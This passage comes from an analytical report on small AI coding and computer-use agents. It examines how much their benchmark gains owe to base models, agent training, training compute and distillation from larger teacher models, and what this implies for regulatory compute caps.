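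The 15-point gain from reinforcement learning in DART-GUI-7B is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues trained the model on 203 tasks from OSWorld, more than half of the benchmark, and used the benchmark's scripts as rewards. On 45 of these training tasks, the full method succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 42% on the whole benchmark. The 45 tasks may have been easier than average, but some of the gain probably comes from training on tasks that were also in the test.

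Cohere's model gives a cleaner measure, because Cohere removed projects that appear in SWE-bench from its training tasks. After two rounds of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning added 3.0 points on SWE-bench and 7.9 on Terminal-Bench v2. It also shortened the agent's attempts and led to fewer invalid commands. Reinforcement learning was a useful last step, but the agent already had most of its ability before it. The final model scored 61.0% in the SWE-bench team's minimal harness.

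Holo3 scored 77.8%, 23 points above its starting model's 54.5%. H Company reported the higher score, and Qwen confirms the lower one. Each company ran its own tests, so some of the difference may come from the setup. The starting model was already a capable agent. Qwen had trained it with reinforcement learning in a very large number of simulated environments, and it did well above the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, which scored 38.1%. H Company describes its own training only as a mix of public datasets, synthetic trajectories and human examples, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these mattered most.

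Qwen3-Coder-Next is one of the best-known small agents, but Alibaba's report on it is less helpful on this question because it gives no agent score for Qwen3-Next, the general model built on the same base. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 66.2%, compared with 52.9% for Qwen3-Next. But their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were almost the same (87.7% and 87.9%).

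In the report's ablations, which change one part of the training at a time, more mid-training on trajectories kept improving scores within the same harness. Skills carried over poorly to other harnesses, especially from OpenHands to SWE-agent. A wider variety of tool-calling formats raised the score on SWE-bench Verified without adding data.

Cohere addressed the problem of switching harnesses by adding data from other harnesses, which made up only 6% of the fine-tuning mix. The model improved by 10% in the OpenCode harness without getting worse in SWE-agent. Agent training evidently consists partly of learning a particular harness's conventions, and a model can learn new ones quickly.

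### The same training on different base models

The base model also matters, since the same agent training does not produce similar agents from every base model of a given size. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), also at Nvidia, fine-tuned three base models on identical data, 16.8 billion tokens for each, and tested them in the same harness.

| Base model | Size | After identical fine-tuning | Developer's own version |
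|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30B-A3B | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120B-A12B | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B-A3B | 61.2% | 69.2% |

The two smaller models are close in size but ended up 33 points apart. The developers' own post-training added only seven to ten points more than the common recipe, although the harnesses may have differed. Once a model has had competent agent training, the choice of base model seems to matter much more than the details of the recipe.

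Yu and colleagues also tested the base models without fine-tuning them. They took successful trajectories from stronger agents, stopped each one just before the edit that fixed the bug, and gave the base model 32 attempts to continue from there. Nemotron 3 Nano succeeded at least once in 13.1% of cases, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in 46.9%. The stronger agent had already done the searching and shown how to use the tools, so the difference suggests the Qwen base is better at writing the repair itself.

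The three bases come from about the same time, so the experiment provides little evidence of how base models have improved over the years. The best source on that is *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* by Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), who ran older and newer base models as agents with no post-training. A base model only continues text and normally fails to use a harness, so they presented each task as a log for the model to continue. They filled in the first few steps from another agent's attempt, after checking that these didn't give away the solution. If the model tried to finish without editing anything or kept repeating an action, they gave it one hint.

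The table combines their results with published scores for post-trained models of the same size from the same developer, all on SWE-bench Verified.

| Generation | Base model, no post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 7.4% | 33.2% (Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (February 2026) | 34.2% | 69.2% |

The newer base model scored 27 points higher than the older one. Post-training added 26 points in the older generation and 35 in the newer. By this measure, the newer base model was about as good an agent as the older model after post-training. Even Qwen3.5-9B-Base scored 21.9%, about three times the score of the older 30B base.

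These estimates are rough because the scores come from three different harnesses and the base models had help with their first steps. In a second harness, the two bases scored 4.0% and 39.2%, a gap of 35 points. The 2025 coding model may also have had extra pre-training on code, in which case post-training doesn't account for all of the 26 points.

The table also can't show why the newer base is better, because Qwen changed several things at once between the two generations. It introduced a new architecture, trained on text and images together from an early stage, and expanded its reinforcement learning. Qwen taught even its "pre-trained only" model the markers that separate chat turns, to make later fine-tuning easier. It doesn't say how much agent data the base was trained on.

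It probably contains some trajectories, since Alibaba's report on Qwen3-Coder-Next, from about the same time, describes putting them into mid-training. Adding them can make a large difference. Qin and colleagues followed a 30B-A3B model of their own through five stages of pre-training. Its score rose from 10.2% at the end of the second stage to 27.3% in the third, when they first added trajectories. The last two stages added only about three more points.

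That third stage also extended the training documents from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, so the trajectories may not explain all of the gain. But Singhal and colleagues changed only the trajectories and still found that they produced most of the gain. Some of the improvement in base models therefore comes from agent training at an earlier stage. A comparison that starts from a recent base model will understate how much agent data contributed, because the "before" score already reflects some of that data.

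However, good agents don't need agent data in pre-training. According to Singhal and colleagues, ordinary pre-training text, including Nvidia's, contains almost no agent interactions. Their 30B-A3B model still reached about 60% on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, with no mid-training. With a third as much fine-tuning, it scored 57.1%. Nemotron 3 Nano, an earlier Nvidia model of the same size, scored 28.5% in Yu and colleagues' experiment after about half that amount again. Nvidia changed both the base model and the fine-tuning data between the two models, so either could explain the difference.

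The size of the base model still matters, particularly at the bottom of the range. SWE-smith's method gave 15.2% at 7B and 40.2% at 32B, though the smaller model also trained on fewer trajectories. *APTBench* (2025), which tests base models with questions drawn from agents' work, found a clear gap between Qwen3-1.7B and its larger relatives, and concluded that a model can be too small to acquire agent skills. It also found that Qwen3-4B did far better than the similarly sized SmolLM3-3B, and attributed the difference to training data.

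Both findings need some caution. Yu and colleagues checked 1,682 of the benchmark's software questions and judged 43% invalid, usually because the official answer was wrong or another answer was equally good. Olmedo's 1.7B model had also reached 18.6% on SWE-bench Verified by then, so if a minimum size exists, it is probably lower than APTBench suggests.

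## Whether training compute fell along with size

Working agents also need less training compute than they used to, but the smallest models didn't take the least. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which scores above 60% on SWE-bench Verified, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The 4B models that passed 20% and 40% took nearly three times as much, because Alibaba had trained their base model on far more text. GPT-4, one of the first models to pass 20%, took roughly 70 times as much as gpt-oss-20b.

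### Estimates for eight agents

Many developers don't publish the token count, D, needed for the formula C = 6 × N × D. The table uses commonly cited totals where they exist and assumed ones elsewhere, so every compute figure in it is an estimate. Scores are for SWE-bench Verified unless marked otherwise.

| Agent | Date | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
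| SWE-Llama 13B | Oct 2023 | 13B | 2.6 trillion | 2 × 10²³ | 0.7% (full collection) |
| GPT-4 in the SWE-agent harness | 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 3.6B | Undisclosed | 3 × 10²³ | 60.7% |
| mini-coder 1.7B | Sep 2025 | 1.7B | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 18.6% |
| mini-coder 4B and CoderForge-Preview-4B | Sep 2025, Feb 2026 | 4B | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 26.8%, 43.0% |
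| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Early 2026 | 3B | 17 to 20 trillion | 3 to 4 × 10²³ | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | 27B | 20 to 60 trillion (assumed) | 3 to 10 × 10²⁴ | 77.8% |

Jimenez and colleagues made SWE-Llama by fine-tuning Code Llama. Meta had built Code Llama by training Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, then on roughly 0.6 trillion more, mostly code. The 1.7B and 4B agents started from Qwen3 models, which are usually said to have been trained on 36 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used only half that many for its smallest models, the 1.7B model would have taken about as much compute to train as SWE-Llama 13B.

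The estimate for gpt-oss-20b comes from processor time. OpenAI says the 120B version took 2.1 million hours to train on Nvidia H100 processors, and the 20B version took almost ten times fewer, or roughly 210,000. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of that maximum. At 40%, the total is 210,000 × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. With 3.6 billion active parameters, that corresponds to about 14 trillion training tokens, which is plausible.

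Qwen3-Coder-Next was built on a general base model, Qwen3-Next, which was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes further mid-training on "trillions of tokens" of code but gives no exact total, so the table uses an assumed range of two to five trillion for that stage.

Qwen gives no training token count for Qwen3.8-27B. Each trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²³ operations, so even 20 trillion tokens would put its training compute well above that of every other small model in the table.

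The GPT-4 figure is Epoch AI's estimate, which relies on leaked details about the training run. It covers the original GPT-4 of March 2023, but the SWE-agent result used a November 2023 version whose training compute OpenAI has never disclosed. Most of the estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. That could account for the difference between 3 × 10²³ and 3.7 × 10²³, but not for the much larger difference between 3 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵.

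### Which earlier model to compare with

Training compute has risen since the small models of 2023. mini-coder 1.7B has about an eighth as many parameters as SWE-Llama 13B, but it took nearly twice as much compute to train. For this pair, the claim that developers shrank their models by training them longer is correct.

SWE-Llama resolved fewer than 1% of its issues, so it is weak evidence of how much compute a working agent needed in 2023. But the comparison with later models shows that developers can now do much more with similar compute. SWE-Llama 13B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Coder-Next each took between about 2 and 4 × 10²³ operations to train, and gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next 70.6%. A cap of 4 × 10²³ operations adopted in 2023 would have looked very safe, yet it would have allowed all three models.

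A cap's effect depends on how much training compute a given score requires, so the better comparison is with the first models that worked. The 4B agents reached GPT-4's score with about 1/23 of its training compute. gpt-oss-20b scored far higher with about 1/70 (between 1/50 and 1/90, depending on how efficiently OpenAI used its processors).

The yearly rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the starting date. GPT-4 came out 29 months before gpt-oss-20b, which means training compute fell by a factor of about 5.7 a year. Counting from April 2024, when the SWE-agent harness came out, would give a factor of about 23 a year, but most of that speed would come from the choice of starting date, because GPT-4 could probably have done this work a year earlier if someone had built the harness.

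Even the slower rate may overstate how fast the training compute needed for a working agent fell. GPT-4 was a general model, and nobody in 2023 was trying to train a coding agent with as little compute as possible. A mid-sized 2023 model given 2025's agent training might have passed 20% with much less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Agent training alone raised Qwen3-4B from 4.0% to 43.0%, which shows how much of a model's ability can go unused without it.

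Comparing two models of the same generation avoids the problem of missing token counts. In Alibaba's own tests, the dense Qwen3.5-27B scored 75.0% and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 70.0%. If both were trained on the same amount of text, which is likely for models of one generation, the second used a ninth of the compute. Its successor, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, closed most of the five-point gap. A developer working under a tight compute cap would therefore choose a mixture-of-experts model, even though it takes more memory to run.

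Desktop agents appear to have followed the same course, though this can't be confirmed without token counts. Holo3-35B-A3B scored 26 points higher than DeepMiner-Mano-72B on OSWorld-Verified, with 3 billion active parameters against 72 billion. Holo3 would have needed 24 times as many training tokens to use as much compute. That is very unlikely, because models from 2024 and 2025 typically trained on more than ten trillion tokens, and 24 times that is more than 240 trillion.

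### Why developers train small models for so long

A model is compute-optimal if no other combination of model size and training data reaches the same quality with fewer operations. The Chinchilla study put the best ratio at about 20 training tokens per parameter. SWE-Llama 13B's base model was trained on about 200 tokens per parameter, Qwen3-4B on about 9,000, and Qwen3-1.7B on about 21,000, which is a thousand times the Chinchilla ratio.

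The Chinchilla formula explains what developers give up by doing this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N its parameters and D its training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from too little data. A developer can make up for a smaller model with more data, but only until the second term alone exceeds the target error.

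The table applies this to a 4B model trained on 36 trillion tokens, using constants from a 2024 replication of the Chinchilla study (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366). All four models would predict text equally well, according to the formula.

| Size | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 21B | 0.4 trillion | 5.0 × 10²² |
| 10.4B | 1 trillion | 6.2 × 10²² |
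| 8B | 1.7 trillion | 8.1 × 10²² |
| 4B | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ |

Going from 21B to 8B parameters takes about 60% more training compute, but going from 8B to 4B takes more than ten times as much. Below about 3B, no amount of training data would make up for the smaller size.

Developers accept the extra training because of what happens afterwards. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the total over its lifetime is

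6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens that all its users process. By this formula, the 8B model in the table becomes cheaper overall than the 21B model once T passes about 1.2 trillion. The 4B model would need about 100 trillion tokens of use to beat the 8B model, so lifetime compute alone is a weaker reason for making a model that small. The more important reason is probably memory. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, give both motives: running costs have overtaken training costs, and phones and similar devices can only hold a compact model. They add that models which reason at length before answering write many more tokens, which makes each parameter more expensive to keep.

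The compute used to train today's small agents is an upper limit on what agents of that standard need, and probably a loose one for the heavily trained 1.7B and 4B models. Their developers were trying to save memory and running costs, not training compute. Under a cap, a developer would train a larger model on less text. By the formula, a 21B model could match the 4B model's text prediction with a 17th of the compute. The exact ratio is unreliable because the formula's constants come from models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter, and predicting text equally well doesn't guarantee equal skill as an agent. It is much more certain that the larger model would need less training compute.

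Longer training also can't explain the whole improvement since 2023. In the formula, it only trades one kind of error for another, and the trade takes more and more compute. It therefore can't explain why gpt-oss-20b outperforms GPT-4 with a 70th of the training compute. That gain required better data, better designs or better training for the task.

### What post-training adds to the total

Imitating trajectories takes very little compute. One pass through Olmedo's 5.5 billion training tokens takes 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations for the 1.7B model and 1.3 × 10²⁰ for the 4B model, excluding the compute the teacher used to generate the trajectories. Each is about 1/6,500 of the model's pre-training compute. Olmedo doesn't give the processor time, but at 40% efficiency one H100 could finish the 4B run in about 92 hours.

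Larger fine-tuning runs still use little compute compared with pre-training. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned a 30B-A3B model on 100 billion tokens, which would have taken 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or half a percent of the compute for pre-training the same model on 20 trillion tokens.

On the assumptions used above, mid-training made up 12 to 25% of the training compute for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Alibaba reports using about 600 billion tokens of text from whole code projects alone, which works out to 1.1 × 10²² operations. The true figure is somewhat higher, because Alibaba also lengthened its training documents from 32,768 tokens to 262,144, and 6 × N × D leaves out the extra work that long text needs.

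Reinforcement learning compute is the hardest to estimate, because developers rarely say how many attempts their models made. Cohere's numbers allow a rough estimate for one round. If a model with 3 billion active parameters makes eight attempts at each of 70,000 tasks, and each attempt is 41,000 tokens long, the average in Together AI's collection, the round totals 23 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it about six, so the round takes 8 × (3 × 10⁹) × (23 × 10⁹), or 5.5 × 10²⁰ operations. A hundred rounds would take 5.5 × 10²² operations, about 15% of the compute needed to pre-train the same model on 20 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning may therefore have become a substantial part of the total for the newest agents, but it would hardly change the estimates for most of the models in the first table.

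Post-training can improve a model far more than the compute it uses would suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more pre-training compute, although these models cost more to run. A cap on total training compute would treat Qwen3-4B as practically the same model before and after its agent training.

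### How fast the compute requirement falls in general

Eight agents, several with guessed token counts, are too few to establish a trend. The broader studies cover many more models, but almost none of their data is about agents.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper articles. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with one change. Each year's models were allowed to use parameters and data more efficiently than the last, as if they had more of both:

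N_eff = N × exp(α′ × t)

D_eff = D × exp(β′ × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates of improvement that the fit estimates. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up to the rate for compute. The main estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, a factor of two to six a year, but takes it from a 2024 study, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

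At 2.7 times a year, the training compute required would have fallen about 11-fold between GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b, not 70-fold. At the top of the confidence interval, it would have fallen 87-fold. But Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded improvements made after pre-training, which were unusually large for coding agents. If ordinary progress in pre-training accounted for a factor of 11, agent training and the other changes would have to account for a factor of about six, which seems realistic given how much the same training improved Qwen3-4B.

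The result from Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain when compounded over nine years, but they saw no gain that large in their data. They can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text. They also say their work is not compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones, because some innovations may help only at large scale.

A later study brings the measurement closer to practical ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using

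score = σ(a × (c − d))

where c is the model's capability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply scores rise as one passes the other. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Because many models had taken overlapping sets of tests, the researchers could compare models that had no test in common. They found faster gains in efficiency than the earlier work had, though broadly consistent with it. SWE-bench Verified was one of the places where a single scale fitted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better there than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, probably because Anthropic had put more effort into coding. An average rate for AI as a whole can therefore be wrong for coding agents in particular.

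#### Whether small training runs benefit

Gundlach and colleagues pose the most serious challenge to these estimates. They tried to find out which innovations made up the 22,000-fold gain, and measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the old method's performance with a fifth of the compute has a gain of five.

The researchers first removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Most of these innovations had reduced the training compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes since the LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced, together reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying their separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to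 about 76-fold, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold unexplained.

In training runs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large training run in 2023, the advantage was 352-fold. Switching from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla advice on how much data to use also helped more at larger scale and added a factor of 3.7. By this estimate, total progress was 3,360-fold, and these two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations would have gained only about 20-fold over the same decade.

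If progress mostly helps large training runs, a low cap would hold up much better than Barnett fears. But this argument is weaker for agents than it first appears:

- Small agents are not small training runs. Those in the first table took between 2 × 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, at least 15 times the level at which Gundlach and colleagues found gains in the thousands.
- Their two large gains were also over before the period in question. GPT-4 and SWE-Llama were already transformers, and the Chinchilla study came out in 2022, so neither change explains what happened between 2023 and 2026.
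- Gundlach and colleagues' data stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and agent harnesses, which they say could have scale-dependent effects of their own.
- Their largest experimental models had only about 29 million parameters. The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude.

Their result matters more for caps far below 10²³ operations, which would push developers down to scales where the transformer's advantage shrinks. Even at those scales, past progress may be a poor guide to progress under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because their companies were scaling up. Developers under a cap would have a strong reason to look for methods that work at small scale, though nobody knows how many exist.

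Gundlach and colleagues also show that the rate of progress depends on the reference model. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Its efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary dense transformers. Comparing small agents with SWE-Llama or GPT-4 raises the same problem, which is a good reason to name the reference model along with any rate.

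Secrecy could slow the fall too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their efficiency gains to themselves, which would slow progress for developers with smaller budgets. So far, companies such as Alibaba and OpenAI have published models built with many of those gains, even when they kept the methods private.

### Why size and price fall at other rates

The number people quote most often for shrinking models is a rate for size. Xiao and colleagues define a model's capability density as

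density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the size that a reference model would need to reach the same score. To find it, they trained reference models of up to 0.8 billion parameters, fitted curves from size to prediction error and from error to benchmark score, and read the curves backwards. Among 29 open base models, the highest density at each date doubled about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the figure as about 3.5 months. Either way, the size needed for a given score would fall by a factor of 11 or 12 a year. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a 2.4B model from February 2024 matches a 7B model released about four months earlier.

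But density can rise without any saving in compute. Xiao and colleagues fix the reference model's training at 1 trillion tokens, regardless of how many tokens the tested model was trained on. In the earlier worked example, a 4B model trained on 36 trillion tokens matched a 10.4B model trained on 1 trillion. The 4B model's density would therefore be 2.6, even though its algorithm was no better and its training took 14 times the compute. Since developers have steadily increased their token counts, some of the reported trend must come from longer training.

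The five tests behind the trend cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programming problems, but not agent tasks. The trend does not seem to hold for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that factual accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The density trend implies a rise of 1.29 points a month. Weak factual recall is less of a handicap for a coding agent than for a chatbot, because the agent can open the files it needs.

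Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general measures. This finding also doesn't show how long those models were trained.

Price has fallen about as fast as size, for partly different reasons. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.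 Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up, and such a premium is unrelated to training compute.

Other studies disagree widely on how fast prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates of price declines from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a token, adjusted for model quality, only roughly halves each year. The price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models write more tokens, which affects an agent that works for dozens of steps more than a model that answers one question. Zhu measured prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest option, which may account for much of the difference between their results.

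Size, price and training compute all depend on the number of parameters, but each also depends on factors that don't affect the other two. The table shows the usual direction of each change for a model of a given ability.

| Change | Total parameters | Price of running it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on much more text | Fall | Falls | Rises |
| Using a mixture of experts in place of a dense model | Rise | Falls | Falls |
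| Storing parameters in 4 bits after training | Same | Falls | Same |
| Cheaper chips or lower profit margins | Same | Falls | Same |
| Letting a smaller model reason for longer | Fall | Falls or rises | Usually falls |
| Better training data | Fall | Falls | Falls |

Price can fall for more reasons than training compute can, so its faster fall is unsurprising. A regulator who used the 13-fold yearly fall in price as the rate for training compute would expect a tenfold safety margin to last about 11 months. The margin would last two years and four months at Ho and colleagues' central rate, and about 16 months at the 5.7-fold yearly rate from GPT-4 to gpt-oss-20b.

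## How much small agents owe to larger models

The compute estimates so far count only a small agent's own training, but larger models helped train most small agents. In the two closest comparisons, learning from a larger model took about a tenth of the processor time that reinforcement learning did. However, a 32B agent has passed 40% on SWE-bench Verified by learning only from its own attempts, and many larger models that small agents can learn from are already public. A cap adopted now would therefore slow small agents less than their past reliance on larger models suggests.

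A compute cap could stop small agents from improving by preventing better teacher models from being built. This would work only if those teachers need more compute than the cap allows, small models have no other good way to learn, and the law takes effect before the teachers are built.

### The teachers behind well-known agents

Two papers name the teacher models used to train their agents: *SERA*, by Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, by Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia. All scores are for SWE-bench Verified, and those in the SERA rows are for a context limit of 32,000 tokens.

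| Student | Starting model | Teacher | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA-8B | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.6 (357B) | 31.7% | 60.8% |
| SERA-32B | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.6 (357B) | 49.5% | 60.8% |
| SERA-32B-GA | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| Open-SWE-Agent | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 61.7% | 80.2% and 72.0% |

Every student in the table scores below its teachers. Those teachers are all open-weight, but closed models have taught small agents too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the training trajectories for SWE-smith's agents and the reasoning for OpenCUA's. A teacher can be fairly small, like the 30B model that taught mini-coder.

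Many of the starting models were themselves distilled from larger ones. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba distilled every Qwen3 model with 14B parameters or fewer, and the 30B-A3B, from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. It first trained the smaller models on the larger models' answers. The smaller models then generated their own answers, and further training moved their probabilities for each token closer to the larger model's. Qwen3-4B has therefore already learned from a larger model before a developer trains it on agent trajectories.

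Alibaba also compared this second stage with reinforcement learning on the 8B model. Distillation brought the model to 74.4% on a 2024 mathematics contest after 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 hours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the amount of feedback, since reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt and distillation gives a target for every token. The hours don't include training the teacher, and the comparison tested mathematics rather than agent tasks.

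The closest equivalent for coding agents also starts from Qwen3-8B. SkyRL-8B, trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher, scored 9.4%, while SERA-8B, trained with one, scored 31.7%. SkyRL-8B probably succeeded too rarely during training to learn much. The gap suggests that the smallest agents depend most on teachers, though one poor result doesn't prove that reinforcement learning without a teacher can't work at 8B.

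### The accusation against Chinese developers

In September 2026 US authorities accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the six included Alibaba, whose Qwen models were the base for every student model in the table. If American models account for most of what Qwen can do, a compute cap on American developers would slow progress in small agents everywhere.

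Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with US ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. All of these people spoke anonymously or through others, and none offered a way to measure distillation's effect.

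The documents establish that the practice is common, but they say little about coding agents:

- Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train Qwen2.5-72B, which is not a small model.
- Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.
- A paper from the same university and the company Meituan comes closest. It used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to do the coordinating.

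SERA's experiments suggest that closed American models may be replaceable as teachers. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on nearly 5,000 trajectories from either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GLM-4.5-Air, two models with similar scores on the benchmark. The student trained on Claude's trajectories scored 30.0%, and the one trained on GLM's scored 38.5%. GLM's trajectories probably worked better because they contain longer and more detailed reasoning, which developers of closed models often hide. When the researchers deleted the reasoning from GLM's trajectories, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%.

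GLM is a Chinese model, and its developers may have learned from American models too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models.

### A student that matched its teacher

SERA is the best-known case of a small agent catching up with its teacher. Its training data doesn't require any tests:

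1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function from a working project and a vague hint about a kind of bug, drawn from a list of 51. It explores the code and changes something, which is often a tidy-up and not a bug fix.
2. The teacher describes its change in the form of a pull request.
3. Starting again from the original code, the teacher tries to reproduce the change from the description alone.
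4. Software measures how many of the original changed lines appear in the second attempt. If the first change had 20 lines and the second attempt reproduces 12, the overlap is 0.6.

Shen and colleagues found that the student learned about as well from trajectories with no overlap as from perfect ones. They suggest that a student at this stage mostly learns how to search a project and turn an intention into an edit, and that correctness may matter more later.

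Ai2 specialised Qwen3-32B separately for three projects, using 8,000 trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air each time. Its *Open Coding Agents* (2026) puts the cost at $1,300. The results depend on how much text the agent can hold at once.

| Project | Student, 32,000 tokens | Teacher, 32,000 tokens | Student, 64,000 tokens | Teacher, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 52.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% | 58.6% |
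| SymPy | 51.1% | 48.9% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Sphinx | 37.1% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

The student matched its teacher on two of three projects, and only with the shorter context, the length it had trained on. Shen and colleagues rate the match as low confidence because the error margins overlap. All three projects are public, so Qwen3 had probably seen their code before.

GLM-4.5-Air wrote every trajectory used to train SERA, so even a clear win would not have shown that the student could do without a teacher. SERA better supports the claim that a small team can copy most of a public model's skill for very little money.

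Dettmers, one of SERA's authors, raised an 8B model from 0% to 24% on SWE-bench in 2024 by repairing its harness, without a teacher or any training. The model often miscopied function names, so he made the harness look for the closest real name, which raised the score to 7%. Making sure that every tool call had its closing tag raised it to 14%, and similar repairs brought it to 24%, when GPT-4o scored about 25%. Some of what looked like a lack of ability in small models was a failure to copy text exactly, and Dettmers writes that Qwen3 later made most tool calls correctly without such help.

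### Agents that learned without a teacher

DeepSWE (an agent, unrelated to the DeepSWE 1.1 benchmark) is the clearest case of agent training without a teacher model. Its developers trained it from Qwen3-32B using only reinforcement learning. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-32B scored 24.4% and DeepSWE scored 42.2%.

Qwen3-32B, the model DeepSWE started from, is not one of those that Alibaba distilled from larger models, but it still learned partly from other models' output. Its first reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, and the Qwen3 pre-training data included trillions of tokens written by Qwen2.5 models. DeepSWE therefore shows that a model can learn to be an agent without a teacher, but not that it can learn all its skills that way.

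The training took 9,180 hours on H100 processors. SERA matched the resulting score in 960 hours, including the time to generate the trajectories. That is close to the tenfold reduction Alibaba found on mathematics.

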